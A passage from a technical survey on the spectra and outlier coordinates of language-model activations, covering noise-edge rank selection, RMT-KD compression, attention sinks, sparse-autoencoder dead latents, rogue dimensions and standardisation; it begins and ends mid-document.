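where Σᵢ means a sum over the rows and the solution is scaled to have a trace of 1. Multiplying any single row by 30 changes the top and the bottom of its fraction equally, so the estimate stays the same. Zhang, Cheng and Singer (2016), in *Marčenko-Pastur law for Tyler's M-estimator*, proved that the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law for standard Gaussian data, and a generalised law for elliptical distributions, which can have much heavier tails. Like the spatial-sign matrix, Tyler's estimator repairs the long token and leaves the noisy coordinate alone. For independent entries, the extension that Zhang and colleagues describe needs more than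 eight finite moments, so it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed example. The estimator also needs more tokens than coordinates, which is rarely a problem with activations.

Giving every token the same length works only if the long tokens are rare or point in different directions. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the example are long and all point the same way. After rescaling, they still add about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to the variance along that direction, well above the noise edge. This often happens in language models, because massive activations tend to occur on the first token of every text and in the same coordinates.

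## Component counts used to shrink models and train autoencoders

Nobody knows the right number of components in real activations, but a researcher can build something from the chosen components and see whether it works. One project used a component count to compress networks, and another used one to train sparse autoencoders. A good result supports the choice of directions only if other directions would have done worse, and only the autoencoder project tested whether they would.

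### Compressing a network to its leading directions

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-KD*, shrink a trained network by keeping the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the noise edge. The "KD" stands for knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, Ettori's master's thesis, describes the method in more detail:

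1. Train the network until its validation accuracy passes a threshold, typically 90% of the expected score.
2. Run a tenth of the training data through it and collect one layer's activations in a d × n matrix X.
3. Compute Σ = XXᵀ/n and its eigenvalues.
4. Estimate the noise variance σ² from the eigenvalues and use it to calculate the noise edge.
5. Keep the k eigenvectors with eigenvalues above the edge, add a fixed linear layer that projects activations onto them, and narrow the following layers from d to k.
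6. Retrain the narrower network, using the previous version as a teacher.
7. Repeat for the next layer, and stop when the network is small enough, accuracy falls too far or k/d becomes too low.

The retraining minimises 0.7 × CE + 0.3 × KL(p_old ‖ p_new), where CE is the cross-entropy loss on the labelled task and KL measures how far the new network's output probabilities are from the old network's.

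The estimate of σ² starts at a quantile of the eigenvalues, by default the median. A least-squares fit then adjusts it to match the Marchenko–Pastur curve to the histogram of eigenvalues. A few enormous eigenvalues hardly move the median, so a long token is less likely to raise the edge and hide weaker components than if σ² were set to the average variance. But the long token's own eigenvalue still exceeds the edge, as does that of a noisy coordinate, so the method keeps both. The method also doesn't subtract the mean activation, so a mean that isn't near zero can produce the largest eigenvalue.

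Ettori and colleagues trained three networks from scratch. Two were versions of the language model BERT, which they tested on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions and judging whether a passage answers a question. The third was ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each network, the last column gives the largest reduction from any of the three rival compression methods they compared.

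| Network | Parameters | Removed by RMT-KD | Change in accuracy | Removed by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 139 million | 80.9% | +1.8% | 48.3% |
| BERT-tiny | 44 million | 58.8% | +1.4% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23 million | 47.7% | +0.7% | 45.4% |

The reported accuracy results are inconsistent. The results table shows gains for all three networks, but the paper's abstract reports a 2% loss and the thesis reports a slight drop for BERT-tiny. The compression is substantial in any case, and BERT-base ran almost three times as fast on two of its three tasks.

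### What the compressed networks show

Ettori and colleagues' experiments don't test their claim that the kept directions are causal. They retrain the network after each projection, so the later layers can learn to use whatever information still reaches them. Even a random projection onto a few hundred dimensions roughly preserves the distances between activations, and a network retrained after such a projection might also perform well. The extra training may also explain some of the gain in accuracy.

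A direct test would be to project the activations onto k random directions, or onto k eigenvectors from below the edge, and retrain in the same way. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports such a control. Comparisons with the rival methods can't replace it, because those methods differ from RMT-KD in how they build and train the smaller network. Ordinary PCA with the same k wouldn't help either, because random matrix theory contributes only the number k. If the mean is zero, the eigenvectors above the edge are the first k principal components, so the two networks would be identical.

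That number depends heavily on the starting quantile. In the thesis, quantiles below 20% removed less than 30% of the parameters and left accuracy almost unchanged. Quantiles of 40–50% removed 60–80% and lowered accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. Above 60%, accuracy fell steeply. This dependence on the quantile suggests that the spectra have no clear boundary between noise and structure. If the activations consisted of Marchenko–Pastur noise and a few strong components, the fit should arrive at about the same σ² from any sensible starting point. The quantile works more like a compression setting, and Ettori recommends 40–50% because that range gave the best trade-off between compression and accuracy.

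BERT-base has 768 coordinates, so with 100,000 activations the edge would be only 1.18σ². If the fit left σ² at the median eigenvalue, the method would keep every direction with more than 1.18 times the median variance. In a smooth spectrum, that is a little under half of the directions. This alone could explain the main result, because a weight matrix that keeps 44% of its rows and 44% of its columns loses 81% of its entries.

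### Attention sinks above the noise edge

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) shows that an attention sink can also produce an eigenvalue above the edge. An attention head computes its output for token i as a weighted average of the value vectors from that token and the earlier ones, yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights Aᵢⱼ are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each i, so some tokens must receive weight even when no earlier token is relevant. Stacking the outputs gives the matrix Y = AV, with one row per token.

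Kim and colleagues study the token-space covariance, C = YYᵀ/d, which compares tokens instead of coordinates. Its eigenvectors are patterns over positions in the text. Before centring, it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as YᵀY/d, so a component that dominates one matrix also dominates the other.

If the value vectors were uncorrelated and had variance s² in every direction, the expected covariance would be

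s²AAᵀ = s² Σⱼ aⱼaⱼᵀ,

where aⱼ is column j of the attention matrix and contains the attention that token j receives from every position. Suppose that in a text of 512 tokens, every token after the first gives half of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens it can see. The first column then has a squared length of about 129, and all the other columns together add only 1.7. The sink produces almost 99% of the total, and in the space of coordinates its direction is that of the first token's value vector.

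Centring would remove nearly all of the sink's effect in this example, because the sink adds the same vector to almost every output. Only the variation in how strongly tokens attend to the sink would remain. Kim and colleagues centre and standardise each coordinate before their main tests, so they mostly measure this variation.

To test whether the leading eigenvector comes from a sink, they select up to eight positions that receive at least half as much attention as the most attended one. The attention columns of these positions span a subspace, and the alignment is the share of the leading eigenvector's squared length that lies in it. A random direction would have an alignment of about k/T for k columns and T tokens, or 0.2% to 1.6% for 512 tokens. The table gives results for two models with about a billion parameters, averaged over 16 texts. One model has a gate, described below, and its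 figures come from before the gate acts.

| Measurement | Model without a gate | Model with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Standardised outputs | 6.2% | 22.0% |
| Standardised, with value vectors shuffled | 19.6% | 51.0% |
| Outputs without standardising | 64% | 32% |

Alignment is at least 20 times the random baseline in both models. Shuffling which value vector goes with which attention column raises the alignment further, so the effect doesn't depend on an unusual value vector at the sink. But the size of the effect depends on preprocessing. In the model without a gate, most of the leading direction lies in the sink subspace before standardising, but 94% of it lies outside that subspace afterwards.

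Such a component has structure, since independent noise wouldn't align with the attention columns. But it mainly reflects how much attention each token gives to the sink, so it doesn't encode a concept. Kim and colleagues' results show that exceeding the noise edge doesn't make a direction meaningful, let alone causal. They studied different networks from those in *RMT-KD*, so their results don't show that RMT-KD kept sink directions.

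### What happens when a gate weakens the sinks

Gated attention makes it possible to weaken the sinks and measure what happens to the eigenvalues. Qiu and colleagues proposed the gate in 2025. It multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

ỹᵢ = sigmoid(xᵢW) ⊙ yᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the token's activation, W is a learned matrix and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. In the experiments, the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

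Kim and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without the gate. At 2.8 billion parameters, average attention to the first token was 14.7% without the gate and 1.1% with it. The outlier mass, the share of variance above the noise edge, fell from 68% to 57% with the gate. The largest eigenvalue fell from 24 to 16 times the edge, and the effective rank rose from 111 to 185. Alignment with the sinks fell only slightly, from 17.4% to 15.6%, but it fell by about a third in models with 410 million parameters.

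A thirteenfold reduction in attention to the first token left more than half of the variance above the edge. Sinks at other positions explain some of the rest. In the gated billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues ignored the first position and removed the directions of the remaining sinks, many of which were at full stops, commas and line breaks. The largest eigenvalue fell by 19%. They also compared a standard model with one that used Softpick, an alternative way of computing attention weights. Attention on the strongest sinks was 24 times lower with Softpick, but the largest eigenvalue was still 13.7 times the edge, compared with 15.4 in the standard model. Most of the outlying variance must have other sources, and these results don't show whether any of it encodes concepts.

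The smaller gated model predicted text slightly better than its ungated counterpart, which suggests that a model trained with a gate doesn't need strong sinks. The gate also suppresses massive activations. In the billion-parameter models, the largest value in the residual stream was 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it.

This difference also distorted the results of linear probes, simple classifiers that Kim and colleagues trained to predict the next token from a model's activations. In layers 8 to 28 of the ungated model, the probes did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Standardising each coordinate removed most of the gap, and training longer at a lower learning rate removed nearly all of the rest. The activations did contain the information, but the large values had made the probes hard to train.

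### Dimensional collapse in attention outputs

Wang and colleagues also studied attention outputs, but after the model combines all the heads in a layer. Their filter removes activations whose norms are more than five standard deviations from the mean, which works well when few tokens have very large norms. Suppose a fraction p of the tokens share one very large norm and the other norms are negligible. The large norms then lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, which is 32 if one token in every 1,024 has a large norm. If more than 1 in 26 do, the figure drops below 5 and the filter keeps them all, so it could fail on a collection of very short texts.

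Attention outputs in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B had an effective rank of 2,523, or 62% of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Five separate samples of 10 million tokens gave almost exactly the same value. The residual stream had an effective rank of 3,611, or 88%. In several model families, Wang and colleagues report effective ranks of around 60% of the maximum for attention outputs and around 90% for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs.

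Without the filter, the residual stream might have looked as collapsed as the attention outputs. When Delisle and Tan included the first token of each text, PC1 accounted for 97% of the variance in this model's residual stream. If the other singular values are treated as equal, adding such a component to a residual stream with an effective rank of 3,611 lowers the effective rank to about 2,390, or 58%.

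Some exceptions remain even with the filter. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream had a lower effective rank (990) than the attention outputs (1,122), and the same was true of Qwen3-8B on computer code. Outlier dimensions are one possible reason, because the filter removes unusual tokens but not unusual coordinates.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the leading directions. They replaced one layer's activations with their projection onto the top singular components and measured the loss on a scale where 0% is the loss with the activations set to zero and 100% is the original loss. Reaching 99% required 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for feed-forward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. They did not retrain the model, so the rest of it couldn't adapt to the projected activations. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because setting the residual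 stream to zero also removes the output of all earlier layers, while setting one attention output to zero leaves the rest of the stream intact.

The low rank plausibly comes from overlap between the subspaces that attention heads write to. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, and each can write to at most 128 dimensions, so together they could fill all 4,096 dimensions equally only if their subspaces didn't overlap. Wang and colleagues give this explanation in the version of their work for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

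### Fewer dead latents in sparse autoencoders

The effective rank also helps explain why many latents in sparse autoencoders are dead, which Wang and colleagues define as never activating in 10 million tokens. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents and 64 active per token, 55–76% of the latents were dead on the attention outputs of three layers, compared with at most 8% on the residual stream of the same layers.

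A likely explanation is that training usually starts from random directions. A random direction lies partly in dimensions where attention outputs barely vary, so its scores tend to be low. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent that never scores among the top k gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it may stay dead.

Wang and colleagues moved the starting directions into the active subspace, which the leading singular vectors span, and called the method Active Subspace Initialization. They replaced the random decoder matrix W with WVVᵀ, where the columns of V are those singular vectors, and set the encoder to the transpose of the new decoder. With 32,768 latents and 50 active per token, the average number of dead latents fell from 16,144 to 4. A standard remedy, which adds a term to the loss to revive dead latents, left 55. The new method also had the lowest reconstruction error,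 0.317, versus 0.322 for the standard remedy and 0.334 with neither.

Wang and colleagues' best-known result, a fall from 87% dead latents to below 1%, comes from autoencoders with a million latents. It required both the new starting directions and SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a latent only when it is active. At that size, the new starting directions alone left more dead latents than the standard remedy did.

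They also ran the kind of control that RMT-KD lacks, starting the latents in a random subspace of the same size. This produced more dead latents, higher reconstruction error and higher language-model loss than ordinary training. The later training was the same in each case, so it can't explain the difference. Their method also brought little benefit on the residual stream, as expected if low rank is the problem. Together with the loss measurements, these results are good evidence that the leading directions reflect something real about attention outputs.

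These experiments are weaker evidence for the figure of 60%, because the active subspace had 768 dimensions, less than a third of the effective rank, and any size from 256 to 2,048 worked acceptably. Low rank also can't be the only cause of dead latents. With 32 active latents per token, 46% of the latents on the residual stream of layer 15 were dead, compared with 7% in layer 7 and 0.3% in layer 23, although the three effective ranks were almost equal. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

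With this method, about 5,300 latents in layer 7 stayed dead, compared with 98 under the standard remedy, although reconstruction was still better. The benefit mostly disappeared when training started with many active latents per token and gradually reduced the number, apparently because the directions drifted out of the active subspace early on.

The new method produced more live latents without making them less interpretable on average. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each autoencoder, 31 from the new method and 30 from ordinary training showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. Few latents from either autoencoder pointed into the directions with the least variance. Those directions may contain no features, or the signal there may be too weak for an autoencoder to learn.

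### Component counts in a power-law spectrum

The rules for choosing a rank are easiest to interpret when the spectrum has a gap between large and small eigenvalues, but many activation spectra roughly follow a power law instead. Liu, Paquette and Sous report exponents below 1 that increase with depth and during fine-tuning in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, and their later *Spectral Lens* has examples from about 0.6 to just above 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* reports steeper spectra, with exponents of 1.1 to 1.3 typical for LLaMA models, in line with those in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*.

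For an exponent below 1, a short calculation shows how many dimensions a variance rule keeps. The sum of the first k eigenvalues is roughly proportional to the integral of x^(−α) from 0 to k, which is k^(1−α)/(1 − α). Dividing by the same expression for all d dimensions gives

share of variance = (k/d)^(1−α).

With α = 0.5, the first k of d components hold a share √(k/d) of the variance. A rule that keeps 90% of the variance keeps 0.9² = 81% of the dimensions, whatever the width of the model. A 70% rule would keep 49%, and a 99% rule would keep 98%. The reported fraction of dimensions depends only on the chosen percentage, and the spectrum has no special feature at the cutoff.

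The table shows the percentage of dimensions that a 90% rule keeps. It uses the full sums because the integral is less accurate for exponents close to 1.

| Exponent | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions | 16,384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 49% | 41% | 36% |
| 1.3 | 15% | 6% | 2% |

At an exponent of 1.3, a wider model appears to use a much smaller fraction of its space than a narrower one, even though their spectra have the same shape. Comparing percentages between models of different widths could therefore be misleading.

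A power law can also reproduce the effective ranks that Wang and colleagues found. With 4,096 dimensions, an exponent of 0.7 gives an effective rank of about 90% of the width, and an exponent of 1.2 gives about 63%. An effective rank near 60% therefore doesn't mean that the other 40% of the dimensions are empty. The attention outputs have some nearly empty directions, since about a quarter of their singular values were below 1% of the largest. None of the residual stream's singular values were below 1% of its largest.

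The exponent is a useful alternative to a count because a very large PC1 has little effect on it if the fit starts at position 100 or later, as in *Spectral Lens*. *Spectral Lens* found that models trained with different batch sizes reached the same loss with different exponents, so equally good models can have different component counts. Models with a steeper slope early in training needed more tokens to reach the target loss. But Liu and colleagues had earlier associated larger exponents with better generalisation, so it is unclear whether a steep spectrum is good or bad for a model.

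RMT-KD's cut-off behaves much like a variance rule on these power-law spectra. With the edge set at 1.18 times the median eigenvalue, it would keep 38% of the dimensions when the exponent is 0.6 and 42% when it is 1, even though neither spectrum has a boundary between signal and noise.

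## Word similarity driven by a few coordinates

A few large coordinates can distort both component counts and comparisons between individual activations. This first became clear around 2020, when researchers compared the vectors that models such as BERT and GPT-2 produce for different words. Nearly all the vectors seemed to point the same way, mostly because of one to five coordinates.

### Why the vectors looked alike

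The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Older systems such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, and the cosines between these vectors agree well with people's judgements of how similar two words are. BERT and GPT-2 produce contextual vectors, which depend on the text around the word.

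In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that contextual word vectors are anisotropic, meaning they are spread unevenly across directions. If they were spread evenly, the average cosine between two random words would be near 0, but in the last layer of GPT-2 it was close to 1. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that many researchers saw this as a defect, because unrelated words then look almost as similar as related ones.

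### Splitting the cosine into coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked whether anisotropy was a property of the whole space or of a few coordinates. They studied the 12-layer, 768-coordinate versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖). They averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table gives the results for one late layer of each model.

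| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than 10.5%. The coordinates responsible in the newer models, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions, have averages far from zero. One coordinate in XLNet's last layer averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

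A coordinate with the same large value on every token would raise all the cosines without much affecting which pairs are most similar. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the recomputed ones explained. After they deleted one coordinate, cosines from the other 767 explained only 2.8% of the variation in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's last layer they explained 82%, but this fell to 23% after three deletions. The results for three and five deletions are identical to three decimal places in every layer of all four models, so one set is probably a mistake.

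With five coordinates deleted, the average cosine stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model. A second finding from 2019 was that, in the later layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, two occurrences of the same word seemed no more similar than two random words, as if context had erased the word's identity. Without the five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random words.

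The most variable coordinates largely tracked position and punctuation. They often had distinctive values on full stops or, as with massive activations, on the first token. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

### Standardising each coordinate

Deleting coordinates requires a decision about how many to delete. Standardisation avoids this by subtracting each coordinate's mean μᵢ and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ, both computed over a corpus:

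zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Suppose four words have three coordinates each. The first coordinate is large and depends on the word's position in the text, and the other two reflect its meaning.

- cat: (10, 1, 1)
- dog: (2, 1, 1)
- car: (10, −1, −1)
- bus: (2, −1, −1)

The means are 6, 0 and 0, and the standard deviations are 4, 1 and 1. Standardising turns "cat" into (1, 1, 1) and "dog" into (−1, 1, 1).

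| Pair | Original cosine | After subtracting the mean | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.89 | −0.78 | 0.33 |
| cat and car | 0.96 | 0.78 | −0.33 |
| cat and bus | 0.73 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At first all the cosines are high, and "cat" is closer to "car" than to "dog" because the first coordinate dominates. Subtracting the mean removes the high similarity shared by all the words but leaves "cat" closest to "car", since the first coordinate still varies the most. Only dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes "dog" the nearest word to "cat".

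Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardisation on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They built one vector per word from its occurrences in 200 to 500 sentences, then compared the cosine similarity of each pair with its rating. Standardising improved the agreement in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. After standardising, the last layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers.

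The alternatives to standardising were less reliable. Subtracting only the mean helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also have very high variance. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks helped everywhere, though often less than standardising did. After removing the mean and the top seven principal components, agreement was still poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but no number of components significantly improved GPT-2's last layer.

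### Disabling the coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models need the large coordinates. If they don't, an analysis could leave those coordinates out and lose little information. The test set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly large effect on the predictions, and zeroing them in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet changed the predictions very little.

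However, they compared each coordinate's share of the total influence with its share of the cosine. With 768 coordinates, the average share of influence is 0.13%, so a coordinate with ten times the average influence has only 1.3%, which would look negligible beside a 99% share of the cosine. They also note that zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

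In the same year, *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported that BERT depended heavily on two coordinates. Each BERT layer ends with layer normalisation, which multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both the scaling factor and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers, and found two in the standard version of BERT, numbered 308 and 381.

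Disabling both coordinates in all 12 layers sets only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero, but it raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling a random pair raised it to 2.31. Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled the two coordinates in BERT models that had already been fine-tuned, or trained further, on specific tasks. Accuracy on the MNLI task, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell by 28 percentage points, while disabling a random pair had almost no effect. When they disabled the coordinates before fine-tuning, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so BERT can largely compensate for their removal during fine-tuning.

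### A link with word frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the BERT experiment five times. On average, MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. They also found that the values in coordinates 308 and 381 correlate with how often a token appears in the training data. For 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where disabling the coordinate did the most damage. For 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate did the most damage in layers near the end of the model.

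In BERT, many tokens normally attend strongly to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Disabling the two coordinates also removed this pattern, which may be why accuracy fell so far.

To test whether word frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. They trained the first on ordinary text with a separator token after every sentence, the second on text with about a tenth as many separators, and the third on text with many common words replaced by random rare ones. The last column shows accuracy after disabling the most damaging outlier.

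| Training text | MNLI accuracy | With the outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, many separators | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, few separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Fewer common words | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model depended least on its outliers, which supports the frequency explanation. But it was also a worse model, and Puccetti and colleagues concede that this may explain part of the difference. The second result fits less well, because if frequent separators made outliers important, fewer separators should have reduced the damage, but it more than doubled. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one. They also found outliers in an image model, whose accuracy on a 100-class test fell from 92.5% to 84.9% without them. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the only cause.

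### Classifying sentences with one coordinate

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested how well a single outlier dimension could classify sentences. They defined an outlier dimension as a coordinate with at least five times the average variance. After fine-tuning eight models on five binary classification tasks, they classified each sentence by whether its value on the highest-variance coordinate was above or below a threshold chosen using the training data.

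With GPT-2, this rule averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On film reviews the two were almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.8%. The rule also worked fairly well for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, where accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.1%. For BERT, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, but the information needed for a task was sometimes in a different outlier dimension. On one question-answering task, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance did almost as well as the full model.

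These results show that a large coordinate can carry useful information, but they don't show that the information was there before fine-tuning. A task with two answers needs only one number, and fine-tuning may have written the answer into a coordinate that already had high variance. Standardising would preserve the rule's accuracy, because it moves the threshold along with the values, but it would reduce the coordinate's weight in measures that combine all the coordinates, such as the cosine.

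### A default preference for common words

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of what some outlier dimensions do. They studied the last layers of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median absolute value was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 such coordinates, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers.

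Setting all the outlier dimensions to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The models also predicted a wider range of tokens without the outliers. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages.

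A model scores each possible next token by multiplying each of the last layer's coordinates by a learned weight for that token and adding the results, so the outlier dimensions' contribution can be measured separately. In Pythia-12B, they add about 5 to the score of "the", even when the model correctly predicts something else, such as "States". In those cases, the other 5,084 coordinates raise the correct token's score enough to outweigh that addition. The outlier dimensions therefore act almost like a constant bonus for common words.

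Five of the eight models showed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, disabling the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and their contributions to the scores nearly cancelled out. StableLM-12B lost 19 points but showed no clear preference for common words. Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted more common words when they disabled its outliers. BERT fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and the two groups selected outliers differently, so they may have studied different mechanisms.

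### Why the studies seem to disagree

Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that the large coordinates don't drive behaviour. The later experiments tested something different, so their results may not contradict this conclusion, although they seem to.

| Study | How they chose coordinates | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timkey and van Schijndel | Contribution to the cosine | Zeroed one coordinate in one late layer | Little change in GPT-2 and XLNet |
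| Kovaleva and colleagues | Extreme normalisation weights in many layers | Zeroed two coordinates in all 12 layers of BERT | Loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53 |
| Rudman and colleagues | Variance after fine-tuning | Classified sentences with one coordinate | Nearly matched the full model in GPT-2 |
| Macocco and colleagues | Median size in the last layer | Zeroed 4 to 38 coordinates together | Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 19 points |

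Studies of the older models probably conflict mostly because they disabled coordinates in different numbers of layers. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's two outliers in the last layer alone did little harm. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and the damage grew as they included earlier layers. In one study of XLNet, the dominant coordinate hardly mattered in the last layer, but in another, disabling two coordinates throughout the model raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4.

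This doesn't explain why the last layer matters so much in newer models. Macocco and colleagues disabled all the outliers together, and a few dozen coordinates could have a large combined effect even if each has little effect alone. The models also differ, and the small effects in OPT and Gemma resemble those in GPT-2 and XLNet.

The ablation experiments all set coordinates to zero instead of fixing them at their average, so they don't show whether a model depends on the coordinates' variation or only on their average value. Macocco and colleagues' analysis of the scores suggests that the average value matters most in the five models that favor common words.

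### Large coordinates in current embedding models

The distortion still affects some models, though it is rare in those designed for comparing texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 models on seven datasets of sentence pairs. The largest coordinate held 41% of the variance in GPT-2 and 15% in Qwen2.5-7B. It held less than 1% in nine of the ten models trained to produce comparable vectors, and 2.6% in the tenth, E5-Mistral-7B.

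In the nine models where the largest coordinate's share exceeded 1%, the cosine had an average correlation of 0.324 with the correct similarity scores, and comparing ranks instead raised that correlation by 0.053. In the other ten, no alternative gave a meaningful improvement. Across all 19 models, this share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the benefit of switching measures.

Parupudi also removed the top ten principal components, which raised cosine's correlation in the nine models from 0.324 to 0.417. As a control, removing ten random directions barely reduced the alternatives' advantage over cosine. In the other ten models, removing the top components lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions contained useful information. The method also improved GPT-2, although a similar one had failed on GPT-2's last layer in Timkey and van Schijndel's test. That test used word vectors,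 while Parupudi's used sentence vectors.

Researchers have also become less certain that anisotropy is a defect. Bernas and colleagues review evidence that attention may produce it, and that spreading vectors perfectly evenly in all directions can conflict with the clusters a classifier needs. Anisotropy could also reflect a useful reduction in the number of dimensions.

### What standardisation assumes and discards

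Standardisation gives every coordinate the same variance, which assumes that differences in variance do not matter for the comparison. This was true in the four-word example because the first coordinate encoded only position. If it had distinguished animals from vehicles, standardising would have weakened the most useful coordinate.

Subtracting the mean also discards any constant value that the model uses, such as the bonus for common words. This is harmless when judging whether two words have similar meanings, but it matters when working out what the model will predict. *Everyone Was Right* makes the related point that a layer's contents have meaning only in relation to whatever uses them. A coordinate with little variance can have a strong effect if the next layer multiplies it by a large weight, and its variance doesn't show this either before or after standardising.

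Standardisation also depends on the choice of axes. If a dominant direction is spread evenly over all the coordinates, they may all have the same variance, and dividing by the standard deviation then leaves the direction as dominant as before. Standardisation also works poorly when a single token has a massive activation. If one token among 4,096 has a huge value in a coordinate and the rest are near zero, its standardised value is about 64, however large the original was.

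A milder correction limits only the extreme values. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* clips only the five most variable coordinates, at three standard deviations. This keeps most of the differences in variance, but the analyst has to choose the number of coordinates and the limit.

Comparing models raises a further problem because each model has its own standard deviations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares directions that classifiers learned from two related models. Without scaling, a few large coordinates dominated the cosines, so they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the data for one model. Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations would put the directions in different units, so the main analysis uses the first model's standard deviations for both. This choice changed the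 cosines by at most 0.025 in any layer.

Standardising sometimes hardly matters. In *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a measure of how strongly a small language model's last layer reflects parts of speech was 0.072 with standardisation and 0.074 without it.

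## One token and the effective rank of the middle layers

Large values on a single token can make a whole layer look almost one-dimensional. In many language models, the measured number of dimensions drops sharply a few layers after the input, stays low through the middle of the model and recovers near the output. Researchers call this pattern a compression valley. Skean and colleagues described it in 2025 and suggested that the middle layers act as an information bottleneck, keeping what matters and discarding the rest.

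Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the drop in effective rank in the middle layers to massive activations on the first token. They still interpret the drop as compression, but their mathematics is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that one token may dominate the effective rank while the other tokens remain as varied as before.

### A bound on the largest singular value

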